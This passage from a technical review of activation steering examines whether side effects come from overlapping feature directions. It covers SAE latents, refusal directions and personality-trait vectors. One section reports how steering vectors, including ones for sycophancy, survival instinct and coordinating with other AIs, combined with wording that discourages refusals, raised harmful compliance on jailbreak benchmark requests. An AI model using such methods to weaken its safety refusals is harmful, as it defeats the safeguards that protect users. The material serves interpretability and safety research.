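Suppose we accept the trend across bands anyway. If the steered direction $d_i$ has overlap $c_{ij}$ with the target direction $d_j$, it splits into two parts:

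$$d_i = c_{ij}\, d_j + \text{(a part perpendicular to } d_j).$$

For a small push, the change in the output is therefore $c_{ij}$ times the effect of steering the target itself, plus the effect of the perpendicular part. At an overlap of 0.5, the target is steered at half strength. The target's words should therefore become more likely as the overlap grows, whether or not the model has a separate feature along each direction. The experiment shows that this shift reaches the output, although later layers could have filtered it out. It is evidence for superposition only if the overlap between decoder directions matches the overlap between the model's own features.

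### Steering with token gradients

Gong and colleagues also steered with gradients instead of SAE decoder directions. They took the token that most strongly activates a neighbouring latent and computed a gradient for it at the latent's layer. The effects were about ten times larger than with decoder directions and hardly depended on the overlap band.

A much stronger effect should show the dependence on overlap more clearly, so this result would be evidence against crosstalk if the researchers had still been adding decoder directions. They were adding gradient vectors, but the bands are based on the overlap between decoder directions. The crosstalk formula depends on the vector actually added, $r_j \cdot v$. Two latents can have decoder directions with an overlap of 0.5 while the gradient vector from one is perpendicular to the other's decoder direction. If that happened here, decoder overlap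 is a poor guide to how much each vector should move the target.

The gradient results are therefore not evidence for or against crosstalk. They do show that steering can move the output a long way towards a target's words without relying on decoder overlap. The gradient vector from the target latent itself worked less well than those from its neighbours, which suggests that the vectors did not isolate the features they came from. Some of them probably did general damage too. Gong and colleagues thought the full-strength vectors had probably impaired the model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so they cut 174 gradient vectors to a quarter of their strength before testing them on HellaSwag, a benchmark of choosing sensible endings to short passages. Even then, 149 of the vectors lowered the model's accuracy, and the average fall was 2.8 points from a baseline of 77.2%.

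These patterns transferred unevenly to larger models. Gong and colleagues collected tokens that activate high-overlap latents in the two small models and added them to the start of prompts for three larger ones. With Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, place names appeared among the 30 most likely next tokens in 28.2% of cases, compared with 24.5% for random tokens. For colours, the added tokens made no significant difference in any of the larger models. The researchers classed only three of the eight word types they tested as generalising well.

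### Whether the pairs were really unrelated

Short descriptions can miss a connection between two latents. If the pairs were related, the side effects could come from useful overlap or from later layers. Gong and colleagues checked 459,229 pairs with an overlap above 0.4, a description similarity below 0.2, and a counterpart in both small models. They gave the descriptions and sample texts to DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5-mini and asked for any plausible link, however indirect. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-5-mini, or both found a link in 27.7% of the pairs.

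Of the two annotators, GPT-5-mini labelled 26.8% of the pairs as related and DeepSeek-V3 only 9.5%. Their agreement beyond chance was low, especially for GPT-2 Small. Some of the links came from spelling. For example, a latent for playing cards and a latent for economic-study authors share the token "card" because there is an economist named Card. Embeddings of the descriptions can't detect a link like this, but the shared token could easily cause the two directions to overlap.

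In a second check, GPT-5-mini chose the more related of two feature pairs, one with high overlap and one with overlap below 0.1. The descriptions were about equally similar in both pairs. It chose the high-overlap pair in 64.3% of 3,800 comparisons. That rate would result if about 29% of high-overlap pairs had a link and the model recognised all of those and guessed on the rest. The 29% is close to the 27.7% from the first check. The regressions therefore don't fully control for meaning. They miss a relation in perhaps a quarter of the high-overlap pairs, and the rest are better candidates for crosstalk between unrelated features. Comparing the steering effects of the two groups would be useful.

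These pairs have counterparts in two separately trained models, which Gong and colleagues take as evidence that much of the overlap isn't accidental. That would support the idea that the training data shapes the overlap. But each SAE has more than 500 million possible pairs, and a pair counted as shared if the descriptions in the two models had a similarity above 0.5, so some of the matches are probably coincidences.

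### Predicting side effects before steering

If crosstalk causes side effects, latents in crowded parts of the dictionary should have more of them. Duan tested this on 300 latents in each of GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each latent, Duan used 48-token Wikipedia passages, including some that activate it strongly, some chosen at random, and some where it is nearly or completely inactive. The steering strength was always 1 and was not tuned.

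Duan measured two things. The first is stability, or how consistently a latent changes the output from one text to another. Let $\Delta\ell_i$ be the change in the model's scores for all possible next tokens on text $i$, and $\overline{\Delta\ell}$ the average change over the set of texts $\mathcal{C}$. Then

$$S = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{C}} \left|\cos\!\left(\Delta\ell_i, \overline{\Delta\ell}\right)\right| .$$

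A value of 1 means that steering always moves the scores along the same line. The second measure, collateral, is the average number of latents that move by more than 0.05 in a fixed panel of frequently active latents from the later SAE. Duan also divides this count by the average length of $\Delta\ell_i$, to avoid penalising a latent just for having a strong effect.

Collateral is more relevant to crosstalk than stability, because low stability can reflect what a latent does. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) describes "pointer-like" latents, which play the same role in every context but don't carry the same information. Steering one of these could change the output differently each time, even without crosstalk.

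The predictors came from the SAE, the model's weights and ordinary activations, without any steering. Decoder crowding is the average absolute overlap between a latent's decoder direction and its nearest neighbours in the dictionary. The direct effect on output words is the length of the decoder direction after it is multiplied by the model's output matrix, which ignores the layers in between. Duan also used the lengths of the encoder and decoder vectors, the angle between them, and statistics on which latents are active together.

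In GPT-2 Small, crowding was the best single predictor of the collateral count, with a rank correlation of 0.466. In Pythia-70M and Llama-3.1-8B, the best predictor was the direct effect on output words, at 0.391 and 0.464. In Gemma-2-2B, the strongest relationship was between the length of the encoder vector and a version of stability, at 0.350. The table shows how well groups of predictors predicted the collateral count for latents that Duan left out of the regression fit.

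| Model | Mean crowding | Geometry of the SAE | Direct effect on output words | All predictors except activation size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.18 | 0.33 | −0.04 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.63 |

The contrast between the first two rows is hard to explain if crosstalk is the main cause of collateral everywhere. The latents in the two models are about equally crowded, but crowding alone gave a correlation of 0.43 in GPT-2 Small and −0.05 in Pythia-70M. One possible reason is that the second SAE for Pythia-70M, where Duan measured the effect, reads the output of the model's last layer. Activations there are about to become word predictions, so a direction with a large effect on output words should move many latents.

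In Llama-3.1-8B, the SAE's decoder vectors vary in length, so steering at a strength of 1 moves the activations further for some latents than for others. Decoder vector length correlated at 0.727 with the size of the change in the output and at 0.414 with the collateral count. The direct effect on output words is proportional to that length, so some of the direct effect's predictive power in Llama probably reflects how far steering moved the activations. In the other three models, the decoder vectors all have the same length, so this problem does not arise.

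Crowding also leaves out the sign of the overlap, so a neighbour at −0.4 adds as much as one at 0.4, even though steering shifts their readings in opposite directions. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) measured an effect of exactly zero in its first steering test on a toy model, because the test pushed a direction the wrong way when the output was already at its floor of zero. If inactive latents in Duan's second SAE also stay at zero when steering pushes them down, the absolute overlap will overstate the off-target effects, and a signed measure might predict them better.

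### Choosing latents in advance

Duan then tested whether the predictions could help in choosing latents that steer cleanly. In each model, Duan fitted a regression to some of the latents and used it to rank the others by predicted stability and collateral per unit of effect. Duan took 25 to 32 latents from the top of the ranking and as many from the bottom, chose them to have similar predicted effect sizes, and steered them on new texts.

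In GPT-2 Small, the clean group had better stability than the messy group (0.61 against 0.54) and less collateral (3.5 later latents moved per unit of effect, against 4.0). The predictors here were only geometric, so this is the best evidence in the study that overlap matters. But the difference in collateral was not significant under the stricter of two corrections for multiple comparisons, or when Duan doubled the steering strength. The difference in stability remained significant in both cases.

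In Llama-3.1-8B, the clean group had about a quarter less collateral per unit of effect (0.21 against 0.28) but was not significantly more stable. The difference in collateral survived correction, and the two groups had almost the same average effect on the output. This comparison used the full set of predictors without activation sizes, and the difference was smaller and less certain with geometry alone. The clean group was better only in stability in Pythia-70M and only in collateral, by about 4%, in Gemma-2-2B, where the two groups' effects differed slightly in size.

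These interventions were very gentle. In GPT-2 Small, the average change in next-token probabilities, measured by KL divergence, rounded to 0.000. General damage from too large a push is therefore unlikely to explain Duan's results. But people who steer models usually need a visible change in behaviour, and it isn't clear that the same predictors would work at the strengths that produce one.

Crowding also affects how strongly a latent must be steered. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar et al., 2026) measured the lowest strength at which each latent related to refusing harmful requests raised the model's refusal rate by ten points. In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, latents with closer neighbours needed less strength, with a rank correlation of −0.546. The neighbours of the easily steered latents were about 3.4 times more aligned with the average direction of the refusal latents, which suggests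 that steering one latent also steers neighbours that help produce a refusal. The correlation was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, at −0.16 to −0.27, and disappeared in Qwen3-8B among the latents that responded at all.

Khan and colleagues left side effects for future work, but their result affects how to interpret Duan's. A user who tunes the strength would push a crowded latent less, so comparing all latents at a strength of 1 may exaggerate the practical disadvantage of crowded ones. Some of the neighbours that move may also contribute to the intended effect, in which case counting them as side effects would be misleading. Dividing by the size of the effect partly corrects for the first problem but not for the second.

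### Overlap that comes from the SAE

Both main experiments measure overlap between decoder directions, which depend on how the SAE was trained. Costa and Tolooshams show this by training different SAEs on the same activations from Pythia-160M. Their most constrained designs reduced the overlap between latents that were active together. But when the encoder had its own weights, as is common, such pairs often had clearly positive overlap. These latents still barely interfered with each other in the encoder, because the encoder direction for one was nearly perpendicular to the decoder direction for the other. The same activations can therefore give large or small decoder overlaps, and a large overlap need not cause crosstalk even inside the SAE.

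Dictionary size also matters. In one layer of Gemma-2-2B, Khan and colleagues found that refusal-related latents had an average overlap of 0.39 with their closest neighbour in an SAE with about 16,000 latents, and 0.55 in one with about 65,000. The model was the same, so its features can't have become more crowded. When Duan replaced the 32,000-latent SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B with 128,000-latent ones, side effects were still predictable, but the clean and messy groups no longer differed significantly in collateral. With geometric predictors alone, the clean group had slightly more collateral, but this difference wasn't significant either.

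An SAE can split one feature of the model into several similar latents, which could produce Duan's result in GPT-2 Small without any crosstalk. The first SAE would then look crowded around that feature, and a second SAE, trained the same way two layers later, would probably split it too. Steering the feature would move several later latents, and each would count as collateral even though only one feature had changed. Even without splitting, the panel may include the steered feature's own counterpart in the later layer. Researchers could check for this by merging later latents with similar directions before counting them, or by counting only those with no apparent relation to the steered latent.

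Gong and colleagues avoid the second SAE by measuring output words, but they still depend on the first because they choose their pairs by decoder overlap. Their results also differ from Duan's in the two models that both studied. Overlap had much larger effects on output words in Pythia-70M than in GPT-2 Small, whereas crowding predicted collateral in GPT-2 Small but not in Pythia-70M. These results don't contradict each other, because Gong and colleagues follow a single chosen neighbour at the most favourable strength, while Duan counts all the later latents that move after a small push. But neither experiment replicates the other, so the evidence for crosstalk in each model comes mainly from one experiment.

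## What happens to side effects when the overlap is taken out

Duan, like Gong and colleagues, compared directions that already overlapped by different amounts, but such directions can also differ in other ways. A stronger test is to subtract the overlap from a single steering vector and steer again, which should remove any side effect that crosstalk causes. Li and colleagues ran this test on steering vectors that changed how often models refused harmful requests. Subtracting the overlap reduced the average side effect by only about 11% to 25%, depending on the model.

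### Overlap with the refusal direction

Li and colleagues steered six chat models (Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5) with nine difference-of-means vectors for behaviours such as sycophancy, openness, survival instinct and opposition to LGBTQ rights, none of which is directly about refusal. They gave the steered models harmful requests from the JailbreakBench safety benchmark, alone or with one of two kinds of added wording that discourage refusals, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. Depending on the vector and the setting, the share of harmful answers rose by as much as 57 percentage points or fell by as much as 50.

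Some of these effects make intuitive sense. For example, steering towards sycophancy generally made models more compliant. But a vector for coordinating with other AI systems made them refuse more, which is harder to explain from the vector's meaning. Reversing a vector roughly reversed its effect, as expected from crosstalk. General damage to the models probably doesn't explain most of these effects, because scores on two knowledge tests changed by at most 3.2 points in four of the six models. Scores fell by up to 8.5 points in Llama 2 7B, and the largest change in Qwen 7B was a 12.3-point improvement.

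To measure the overlap, the researchers took the cosine between each steering vector and the model's refusal direction $\hat r$, the difference-of-means vector between harmful and harmless instructions. They summarised each vector's effect as

$$\text{slope} = \frac{A(1.5) - A(-1.5)}{3},$$

where $A(m)$ is the share of harmful answers at steering strength $m$. They then fitted a straight line to the slopes and cosines in each model. Vectors that pointed against the refusal direction tended to increase harmful answers, and vectors that pointed along it tended to reduce them. The table gives the share of variance in the slopes that the cosine explains, and the average reduction in the side effect after the researchers subtracted the overlap.

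| Model | Requests alone | First added wording | Second added wording | Reduction after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 66% | 2% | 88% | 10.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 90% | 87% | 94% | 24.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 85% | 87% | 64% | 14.7% |
| Qwen 7B | 92% | 85% | 88% | 19.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 61% | 91% | 98% | 19.8% |
| Qwen 32B | 84% | 88% | 91% | 19.1% |

The paper's main regression uses the first added wording, where the cosine explains at least 85% of the variance in five models and almost none in Qwen 3B. The Qwen 3B result is probably not very informative, because steering changed the model's share of harmful answers by only 1.4 points on average in that setting, leaving little variance to explain, and the model follows the trend in the other two settings.

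A bigger concern is that each regression seems to rest on nine points, one for each behaviour. The p-value of 0.696 that Li and colleagues report for Qwen 3B's correlation of 0.15 is consistent with nine points. With a sample that small, a correlation of −0.93 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.70 to −0.98, so the cosine might explain anywhere from half to nearly all of the variance. The cosines also fall into two groups, one along the refusal direction and one against it, so any other property that separates those groups would correlate with the side effect too.

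### Subtracting the refusal component

The next step was to remove each vector's component along the refusal direction:

$$v^{\perp} = v - (v \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r .$$

Removing the component along $\hat r$ from the steering vector gives $v^\perp$. This changes only the steering vector, whereas directional ablation changes the model's own activations. If the whole side effect came from that component, steering with $v^\perp$ would leave refusals unchanged. In Qwen 14B with the first added wording, the average change in the share of harmful answers fell only from 20.6 points to 17.4.

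The overlap may predict the side effect so well but account for so little of it because it is correlated with another overlap that the researchers haven't measured. Suppose refusal depends on two perpendicular directions, and the researchers know only one. Every 0.1 that a vector adds along the known direction lowers the share of harmful answers by 2 percentage points, and every 0.1 along the unknown direction lowers it by 4. A vector with components of −0.3 along the known direction and −0.6 along the unknown one raises the share by 30 points, and a vector with components of 0.2 and 0.4 lowers it by 20. The known component predicts both effects perfectly because the unknown one is always twice as large. But removing the known component only reduces the effects to 24 and 16 points, a 20% reduction.

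The regression and the subtraction test also measure the side effect differently. The regression slope is the difference between the two ends of the range, while the subtraction test measures the reduction in the average absolute change across all strengths and behaviours. If a vector raises harmful answers by 10 points whether it is added or subtracted, its slope is 0, but it contributes a change of 10 points to the average. Small random changes also add to the average, so it would stay above zero even if the systematic effect vanished. These random changes could matter where the original effect was only a few points, as in Qwen 3B, but they can't explain most of the 17.4 points that remained in Qwen 14B.

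### Why most of the effect remains

Li and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that refusal has several directions, so a vector perpendicular to $\hat r$ can still overlap with the others. They cite Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), who found several independent directions that control refusal. The other is that later layers rebuild the removed component. The rest of the steering vector reaches those layers intact, and their computations may turn it into a change along the refusal direction.

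If the first explanation is right, most of the side effect could still be crosstalk, and removing every refusal direction at once should eliminate it. If the second is right, projecting out refusal directions at the steering layer would not eliminate the side effect, and the refusal component should reappear a few layers after the researchers add $v^\perp$. Li and colleagues report neither measurement and leave removing several directions to future work. The first explanation has more independent support, but their data fit either.

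In both cases, the rest of the vector must be related to the part the researchers removed. About 80% of the side effect survives the removal, and the original side effect closely follows the cosine, so the surviving part must mostly follow the cosine too. The contrasting answers used to build each vector could produce this relationship. For example, a vector that separates answers opposing LGBTQ rights from answers supporting them may also contain much of what the model represents about harmful content. The increase in refusals would then be a direct effect of a badly isolated vector. Steering Qwen models with this vector also sharply increased their refusals of harmless requests, so its contents affect refusal quite broadly.

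A third possibility, which the paper doesn't discuss, is that $\hat r$ doesn't match the read direction for refusal. Because $\hat r$ is a difference between average activations, it estimates the write direction, which may be different. Suppose the write direction is $(1, 0)$ and the read direction is $(1, -0.75)$. Adding the vector $(0.3, -0.4)$ changes the reading by 0.6. Projecting out the write direction leaves $(0, -0.4)$, which still changes the reading by 0.3. Half of the crosstalk remains, even though the new vector has no overlap with $\hat r$.

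A follow-up paper, *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), uses optimisation to search for a direction whose removal from the steering vector keeps the model safe while preserving the intended effect, instead of choosing the direction in advance. This should find a better direction to remove than $\hat r$ if the problem was a missing refusal direction or a mismatch between reading and writing. But the result of the optimisation also depends on everything the later layers do. It could succeed by removing a part of the vector that had no overlap with refusal but that later layers would have turned into a change in refusal. Success would therefore show that the side effect is separable from the intended effect, but not that overlap caused it.

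The reduction of 11% to 25% also does not directly measure how much of the side effect is crosstalk. If either of two directions can turn a refusal into an answer, removing one may change very little even though it had a real influence. On the other hand, the formula shortens the steering vector, by about 5% at a cosine of 0.3, and the weaker steering could account for a little of the reduction.

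### Perpendicular personality vectors

Ong and colleagues scored 67 behaviours, while Li and colleagues looked at a single side effect. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) looked at five traits that might all affect each other. They steered Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B towards and away from the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The steered models answered interview-style personality questions, and GPT-4o-mini rated every trait from 1 to 5. The effect on each trait is the difference between its ratings under positive and negative steering.

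The original vectors overlapped substantially, so the researchers tried five ways of reducing the overlap. Symmetric orthonormalisation, the strictest of the methods that treat all traits alike, adjusts all the vectors together so that every pair is perpendicular. It left the intended effects about as strong as before. The largest effect on another trait, averaged over the five vectors, fell from 3.08 points to 2.86 in Llama and from 2.62 to 2.24 in Ministral. Steering Llama towards openness still changed neuroticism by 3.0 points, slightly more than it changed openness.

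Bhandari and colleagues conclude that removing geometric overlap does not make the traits independent. This holds for overlap between the steering vectors, but a steering vector can be perpendicular to the others and still overlap with the model's own representations of the other traits. For example, suppose two trait vectors are 60 degrees apart, which is an overlap (cosine) of 0.5. The symmetric method makes them perpendicular by turning each outwards by 15 degrees. The first new vector is then only 75 degrees from the second original vector, an overlap of 0.26. If the original vector was the right estimate of the second trait, about half of the crosstalk remains.

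With five traits, the squared overlaps between one new vector and the five original ones add up to 1. The paper reports that the new vectors retained 0.83 to 0.94 of their original signal. If these figures are cosines between each new vector and its original, the least preserved vector's squared overlaps with the other four original vectors add up to $1 - 0.83^2 = 0.31$. That is equivalent to an overlap of 0.56 with just one of them.

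Greedy orthogonalisation, another of the five methods, gives a better test. It handles the traits in sequence and makes each new vector perpendicular to all the previous ones, so the last vector is perpendicular to the other four original vectors, whatever the order. Yet every vector in Llama still moved some other trait by about 1.9 points or more, and every vector in Ministral did so by at least 1.5. This counts against a simple account in which each trait has one direction, the original vectors estimate those directions well, and crosstalk between them causes the side effects. However, the greedy method distorted the vectors badly. Steering Llama "towards" conscientiousness lowered its rating for that trait by 3.0 points, so it's unclear what some of these vectors represented.

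The ratings themselves could also produce some of the interference. GPT-4o-mini rated every trait from the same kind of answers, and a relaxed, friendly answer is likely to seem both more agreeable and less neurotic. Even steering that changed only one trait might therefore appear to have side effects. The averages come in steps of an eighth, a ninth or a tenth of a point, which suggests that each covers only eight to ten questions, so small differences between methods mean little.

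Removing the overlap also seemed to reduce fluency, which was lower for every trait than in the group's earlier work. For extraversion, it fell from 4.9 to 3.8 under positive steering and from 4.3 to 3.6 under negative steering. That earlier paper, *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), had found that strict orthogonality reduced the dependence between traits but substantially weakened steering. Some of the overlap may therefore be a shared component needed to express the traits. In a possible example from *PERSONA* (2026), "nervous" and "careless" have similar vectors, probably because texts often describe anxious people as inattentive or clumsy.

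Low overlap between vectors is therefore weak evidence that they will steer independently. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reports that training trait vectors one after another, instead of separately, greatly reduces their overlap, and treats this as validation that the vectors will combine well. Bhandari and colleagues' results suggest that researchers also need to measure each vector's effects on the other traits.

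### Setting a trait instead of pushing it

Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, report a larger improvement. They steered Llama 2 7B towards pairs of traits, such as seeking power and coordinating with other AIs, whose vectors had an overlap of 0.87. They varied the strength of one trait and measured the standard deviation of the other trait's score. For strongly overlapping pairs, it averaged 1.51 with ordinary steering and 0.83 with their method, a reduction of 45%.

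The method gives each trait its own coordinate, so that changing one coordinate does not change the others. It also sets the coordinate to a chosen value instead of adding a fixed amount, much as clamping does for an SAE latent. Setting the value seems to explain most of the improvement. Wealth-seeking and short-sightedness had an overlap of only 0.03, so there was almost none to remove, but wealth-seeking's sensitivity to short-sightedness still fell from 0.57 to 0.22.

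Ogasawara and colleagues also tested setting the traits one after the other without the separate coordinates. For strongly overlapping pairs, the sensitivity was 0.98 for the trait they set first and 0.36 for the second. The average, 0.67, is lower than the 0.83 with separate coordinates. The coordinates removed the dependence on order, which is useful in practice, but they did not reduce the interference overall. This makes sense because changing one of the new coordinates still moves the activation along the original, overlapping trait vector. The method controls how far the activation moves but leaves the overlap in place, so we can infer little from its success about how much crosstalk there was.

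### Learning what a vector does

One could also ignore overlap and learn the effects of steering from examples. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, did this in Gemma 2 2B with a method called SAE-targeted steering, or SAE-TS. For each of 50,000 steering vectors, they generated text with the steered model, then ran that text back through the model and recorded how the average activity of 16,384 SAE latents had changed. They fitted a linear map from the steering vector $x$ to the changes $\hat y$:

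$$\hat y = xM + b .$$

Column $M_j$ shows how each dimension of the steering vector affects latent $j$, and $b$ is the change that tends to occur whichever vector one adds. To target latent $j$, they used

$$s = \frac{M_j}{\lVert M_j\rVert} - \frac{Mb}{\lVert Mb\rVert} .$$

The first term is the direction that the map predicts will raise latent $j$ most. The second term counteracts the changes common to steering in general.

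Chalnev and colleagues tested the method on nine topics and styles, multiplying a score for the intended content by a score for coherence. It scored higher than both decoder directions and difference-of-means vectors on seven of the nine. For London, it scored 0.58 and the other two methods scored below 0.01. These scores don't directly measure off-target effects, and coherent text can still have many of them. At very high strengths, the London vector produced text almost entirely about fashion shows and art exhibitions in the city.

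The intermediate measurements are more relevant to crosstalk. One latent responded to months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", but steering with its decoder direction made the model write the digits of years. Another responded to the word "say", and steering with it increased the activity of a latent for "hello". A year often follows a month in a date, so the first effect looks like the model using the month to predict what comes next, which could happen even if the directions for months and years didn't overlap.

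In an earlier experiment on the first-generation Gemma 2B, Chalnev and colleagues searched for wedding-related latents by similarity of steering effect and by similarity of decoder direction. Eleven, including "venue" and "bride and groom", turned up only in the search by steering effect, two only in the search by decoder direction, and five in both. The researchers selected these latents by hand, so the counts are only illustrative, but they suggest that decoder overlap misses many latents with related effects.

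The method reduces side effects indirectly. In principle, the map can be inverted to find a vector that raises one latent and leaves the others unchanged, but when Chalnev and colleagues tried this, it did worse than SAE-TS on all nine tasks. They think the simpler formula works because they had scaled every training vector to raise the model's prediction loss by the same amount. A vector that disturbed many things at once was scaled to a smaller size, so its effect on any one latent looked weaker, and the map learned to favour directions with fewer side effects. The map describes total effects on generated text, including crosstalk, later processing and the influence of each new word on the next, so better steering with it cannot show which of these it has reduced.

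### Weighting the damage

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, start from a formula that resembles crosstalk. If steering moves an activation from $h$ to $x$, they define collateral damage as the expected squared movement along the directions $w$ of other features:

$$D(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[(w \cdot (x-h))^2\big] = (x-h)^\top \Sigma\,(x-h), \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[w w^\top].$$

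The COAST method keeps the length of the activation fixed and sets its cosine with the target direction to a chosen value. Among the activations that meet both conditions, it searches for the one that does the least damage.

Nobody has a complete list of a model's features, so the researchers replace $\Sigma$ with the second moment of the activations, $\mathbb{E}[hh^\top]$, which they estimate from 100,000 tokens of web text. If $h$ is a sum of feature values $f_i$ times directions $w_i$, this is

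$$\mathbb{E}[hh^\top] \approx \sum_i \mathbb{E}[f_i^2]\, w_i w_i^\top + \sum_{i \neq j} \mathbb{E}[f_i f_j]\, w_i w_j^\top .$$

Movement along directions that the model uses often or strongly therefore counts as more damaging.

In Qwen2.5 14B, this measure had a correlation stronger than −0.9 with accuracy on each of six small benchmarks. But each data point was one steering method at one strength. Stronger steering moves the activations further and also lowers accuracy, so almost any measure that grows with steering strength would correlate with the drop in accuracy. The plain distance between $x$ and $h$ might correlate just as strongly.

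Comparing COAST with Slerp is a better test of the weighting. Slerp turns the activation straight towards the target while keeping its length, which is the best solution if movement in every direction is equally damaging. Averaged over steering strengths, COAST's accuracy was 0.3 points higher than Slerp's in two models, 0.3 points lower in a third and almost identical in Qwen. On the mathematics benchmark, it was higher in all four, by 0.3 to 2.3 points. The weighting seems to help a little at most. However, COAST starts from the Slerp solution and took only one optimisation step in these experiments, so a full optimisation might produce a larger difference.

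Nguyen and colleagues also prove that Slerp best limits the worst-case damage when one knows only that the other features are nearly perpendicular to the target. This is roughly the case in superposition with evenly spread directions, so COAST should have an advantage only when the important directions are unevenly arranged, for example in clusters.

Even a large advantage would not show that superposition was responsible, because very different arrangements of features can have the same second moment. Suppose two features are each present on 10% of tokens, always with a value of 1. In one model their directions are perpendicular, and whenever one is present, the other is present half the time. In another model they never occur together, but their directions have an overlap of 0.5. With suitable axes, both models have the second moment

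$$\mathbb{E}[hh^\top] = 0.1 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

COAST would treat the two models identically. But steering the first feature by 8 shifts the reading of the second by 4 in the model with overlap, and by nothing in the model where the features merely occur together. (COAST scales activations to length 1 before computing the matrix, which changes the numbers but not the argument.)

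The second moment doesn't determine the number of features either. Three features at 120 degrees to each other in a plane, each present alone on 2% of tokens, give a second moment of 0.03 times the identity matrix. Two perpendicular features, each present alone on 3% of tokens, give the same matrix. Steering one feature disturbs the others only in the first arrangement, which is the only one with superposition.

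Telling overlap apart from co-occurrence as the cause of side effects requires an estimate of the individual feature directions. Nguyen and colleagues considered building $\Sigma$ from an SAE's decoder directions, weighted by how strongly each latent is usually active, but decided against it because training SAEs takes too much compute and this version omits the terms for features that occur together. That omission would be useful in a test for superposition. If the SAE version predicted side effects better than the full second moment at the same steering strength, overlap would be the more likely cause, provided that the SAE's directions matched the model's features.

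## Side effects produced by the model's later layers

Li and colleagues suggested that later layers might rebuild the refusal component they had removed from a steering vector. Something similar could happen with any feature, because later layers compute with whatever activation they receive. Suppose the next layer adds $F(h)$ to the residual stream. After a small push $\alpha v$, the reading of feature $j$ on the far side of that layer changes by about

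$$\alpha\,(r_j \cdot v) + \alpha\,(r_j \cdot J v),$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $F$ at $h$. The first term is the overlap at the point of injection. The second is what the layer computes from the push, and it can be large even if $r_j \cdot v = 0$. For example, if a layer reads how thorough an answer should be and writes half that value along a perpendicular direction for expressing uncertainty, a push of 8 towards thoroughness raises uncertainty by 4.

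Such a connection can arise without interference. The two behaviours may naturally occur together, as when a thorough answer makes more claims and so has more to hedge. The steered model's own text can also link them, because each word it writes becomes input for the next.

The second term can still contain crosstalk. If $v$ overlaps with the direction the layer uses to read a third feature, the layer will react as if that feature were present, and later layers will pass the error on.

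### How far a push travels

*One Model, Many Minds* (2026) reports that steering turned the last token's activation by about 12 degrees at the steering layer and by more than 40 degrees at the final layer. This suggests that later layers do more than pass the steering vector along and add their usual outputs, since the steered and unsteered activations would then usually become more alike in direction as the residual stream grew. The effects of different steering vectors can also converge. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), the changes produced by vectors for 18 concepts pointed increasingly along one shared direction between layers 28 and 41.

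In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) give a rough idea of how quickly a steering effect leaves its original direction. They steered Llama-3.1-8B at layer 20 with a difference-of-means vector for a compliant persona. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, although more than half of the answers were degenerate rather than compliant. They then removed the steered activation's component along the persona direction at one layer at a time. Removing it at layer 20 brought refusals back to 96.8%, but this mostly just cancels the added vector. Refusals rose to 85.9% with removal at layer 22, and to only 49.8% at layer 24. The layers in between had apparently turned much of the steering into changes along other directions. Removing a random direction at layer 22 had no effect.

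Much of this spread seems to follow a limited set of routes. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) traced refusal steering through the connections between model components in three small models and found that about 10% of the connections recovered 85% of the effect. In two of the models, it also compared refusal vectors obtained by three methods. The cosines between these vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, but the connections that carried one vector's effect also carried the others' effects. A low cosine between two vectors is therefore weak evidence that they'll have different effects. But the vectors shared a small set of important dimensions, so the part of the vectors that lies in those dimensions may have produced much of the effect.

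Another route is attention, the mechanism by which a model takes information from earlier tokens. Each attention head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier one. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied steering that adds a vector $\lambda r$ to the queries. For keys of dimension $d$, this changes the gap between the scores of tokens $a$ and $b$ by

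$$\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{d}}\; r \cdot (k_a - k_b).$$

In contexts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens normally received 80% of the attention, and steering often moved attention away from them. Luo and colleagues removed only the part of the steering vector that caused this shift, in the heads most prone to it. The loss of performance on other tasks fell by a factor of five to seven, and steering kept over 95% of its intended effect. A model can therefore become worse at reasoning because it attends less to the relevant words, without any change to a "reasoning" feature.

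It isn't clear how much this matters when the vector enters the residual stream instead. Cheng and colleagues held every attention score at its unsteered value and found that refusal steering lost only 8.83% of its effect. Most of the important connections led into the fully connected layers and the attention values, which determine what information attention moves. But their experiment measured the intended effect, and side effects could depend more on attention scores.

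### Associations without a steering vector

If two behaviours are linked in the model or in ordinary language, asking for one should change the other. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested this with 12 styles and three models in *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*. They prompted each model to adopt a style, such as being concise, and a judge model compared the answer with one written without a style instruction. The judge rated the concise answer as more expert in 25.6% of comparisons, compared with the roughly 50% expected if concision had no effect on apparent expertise. It rated answers prompted to be efficient as more helpful in 33.8%.

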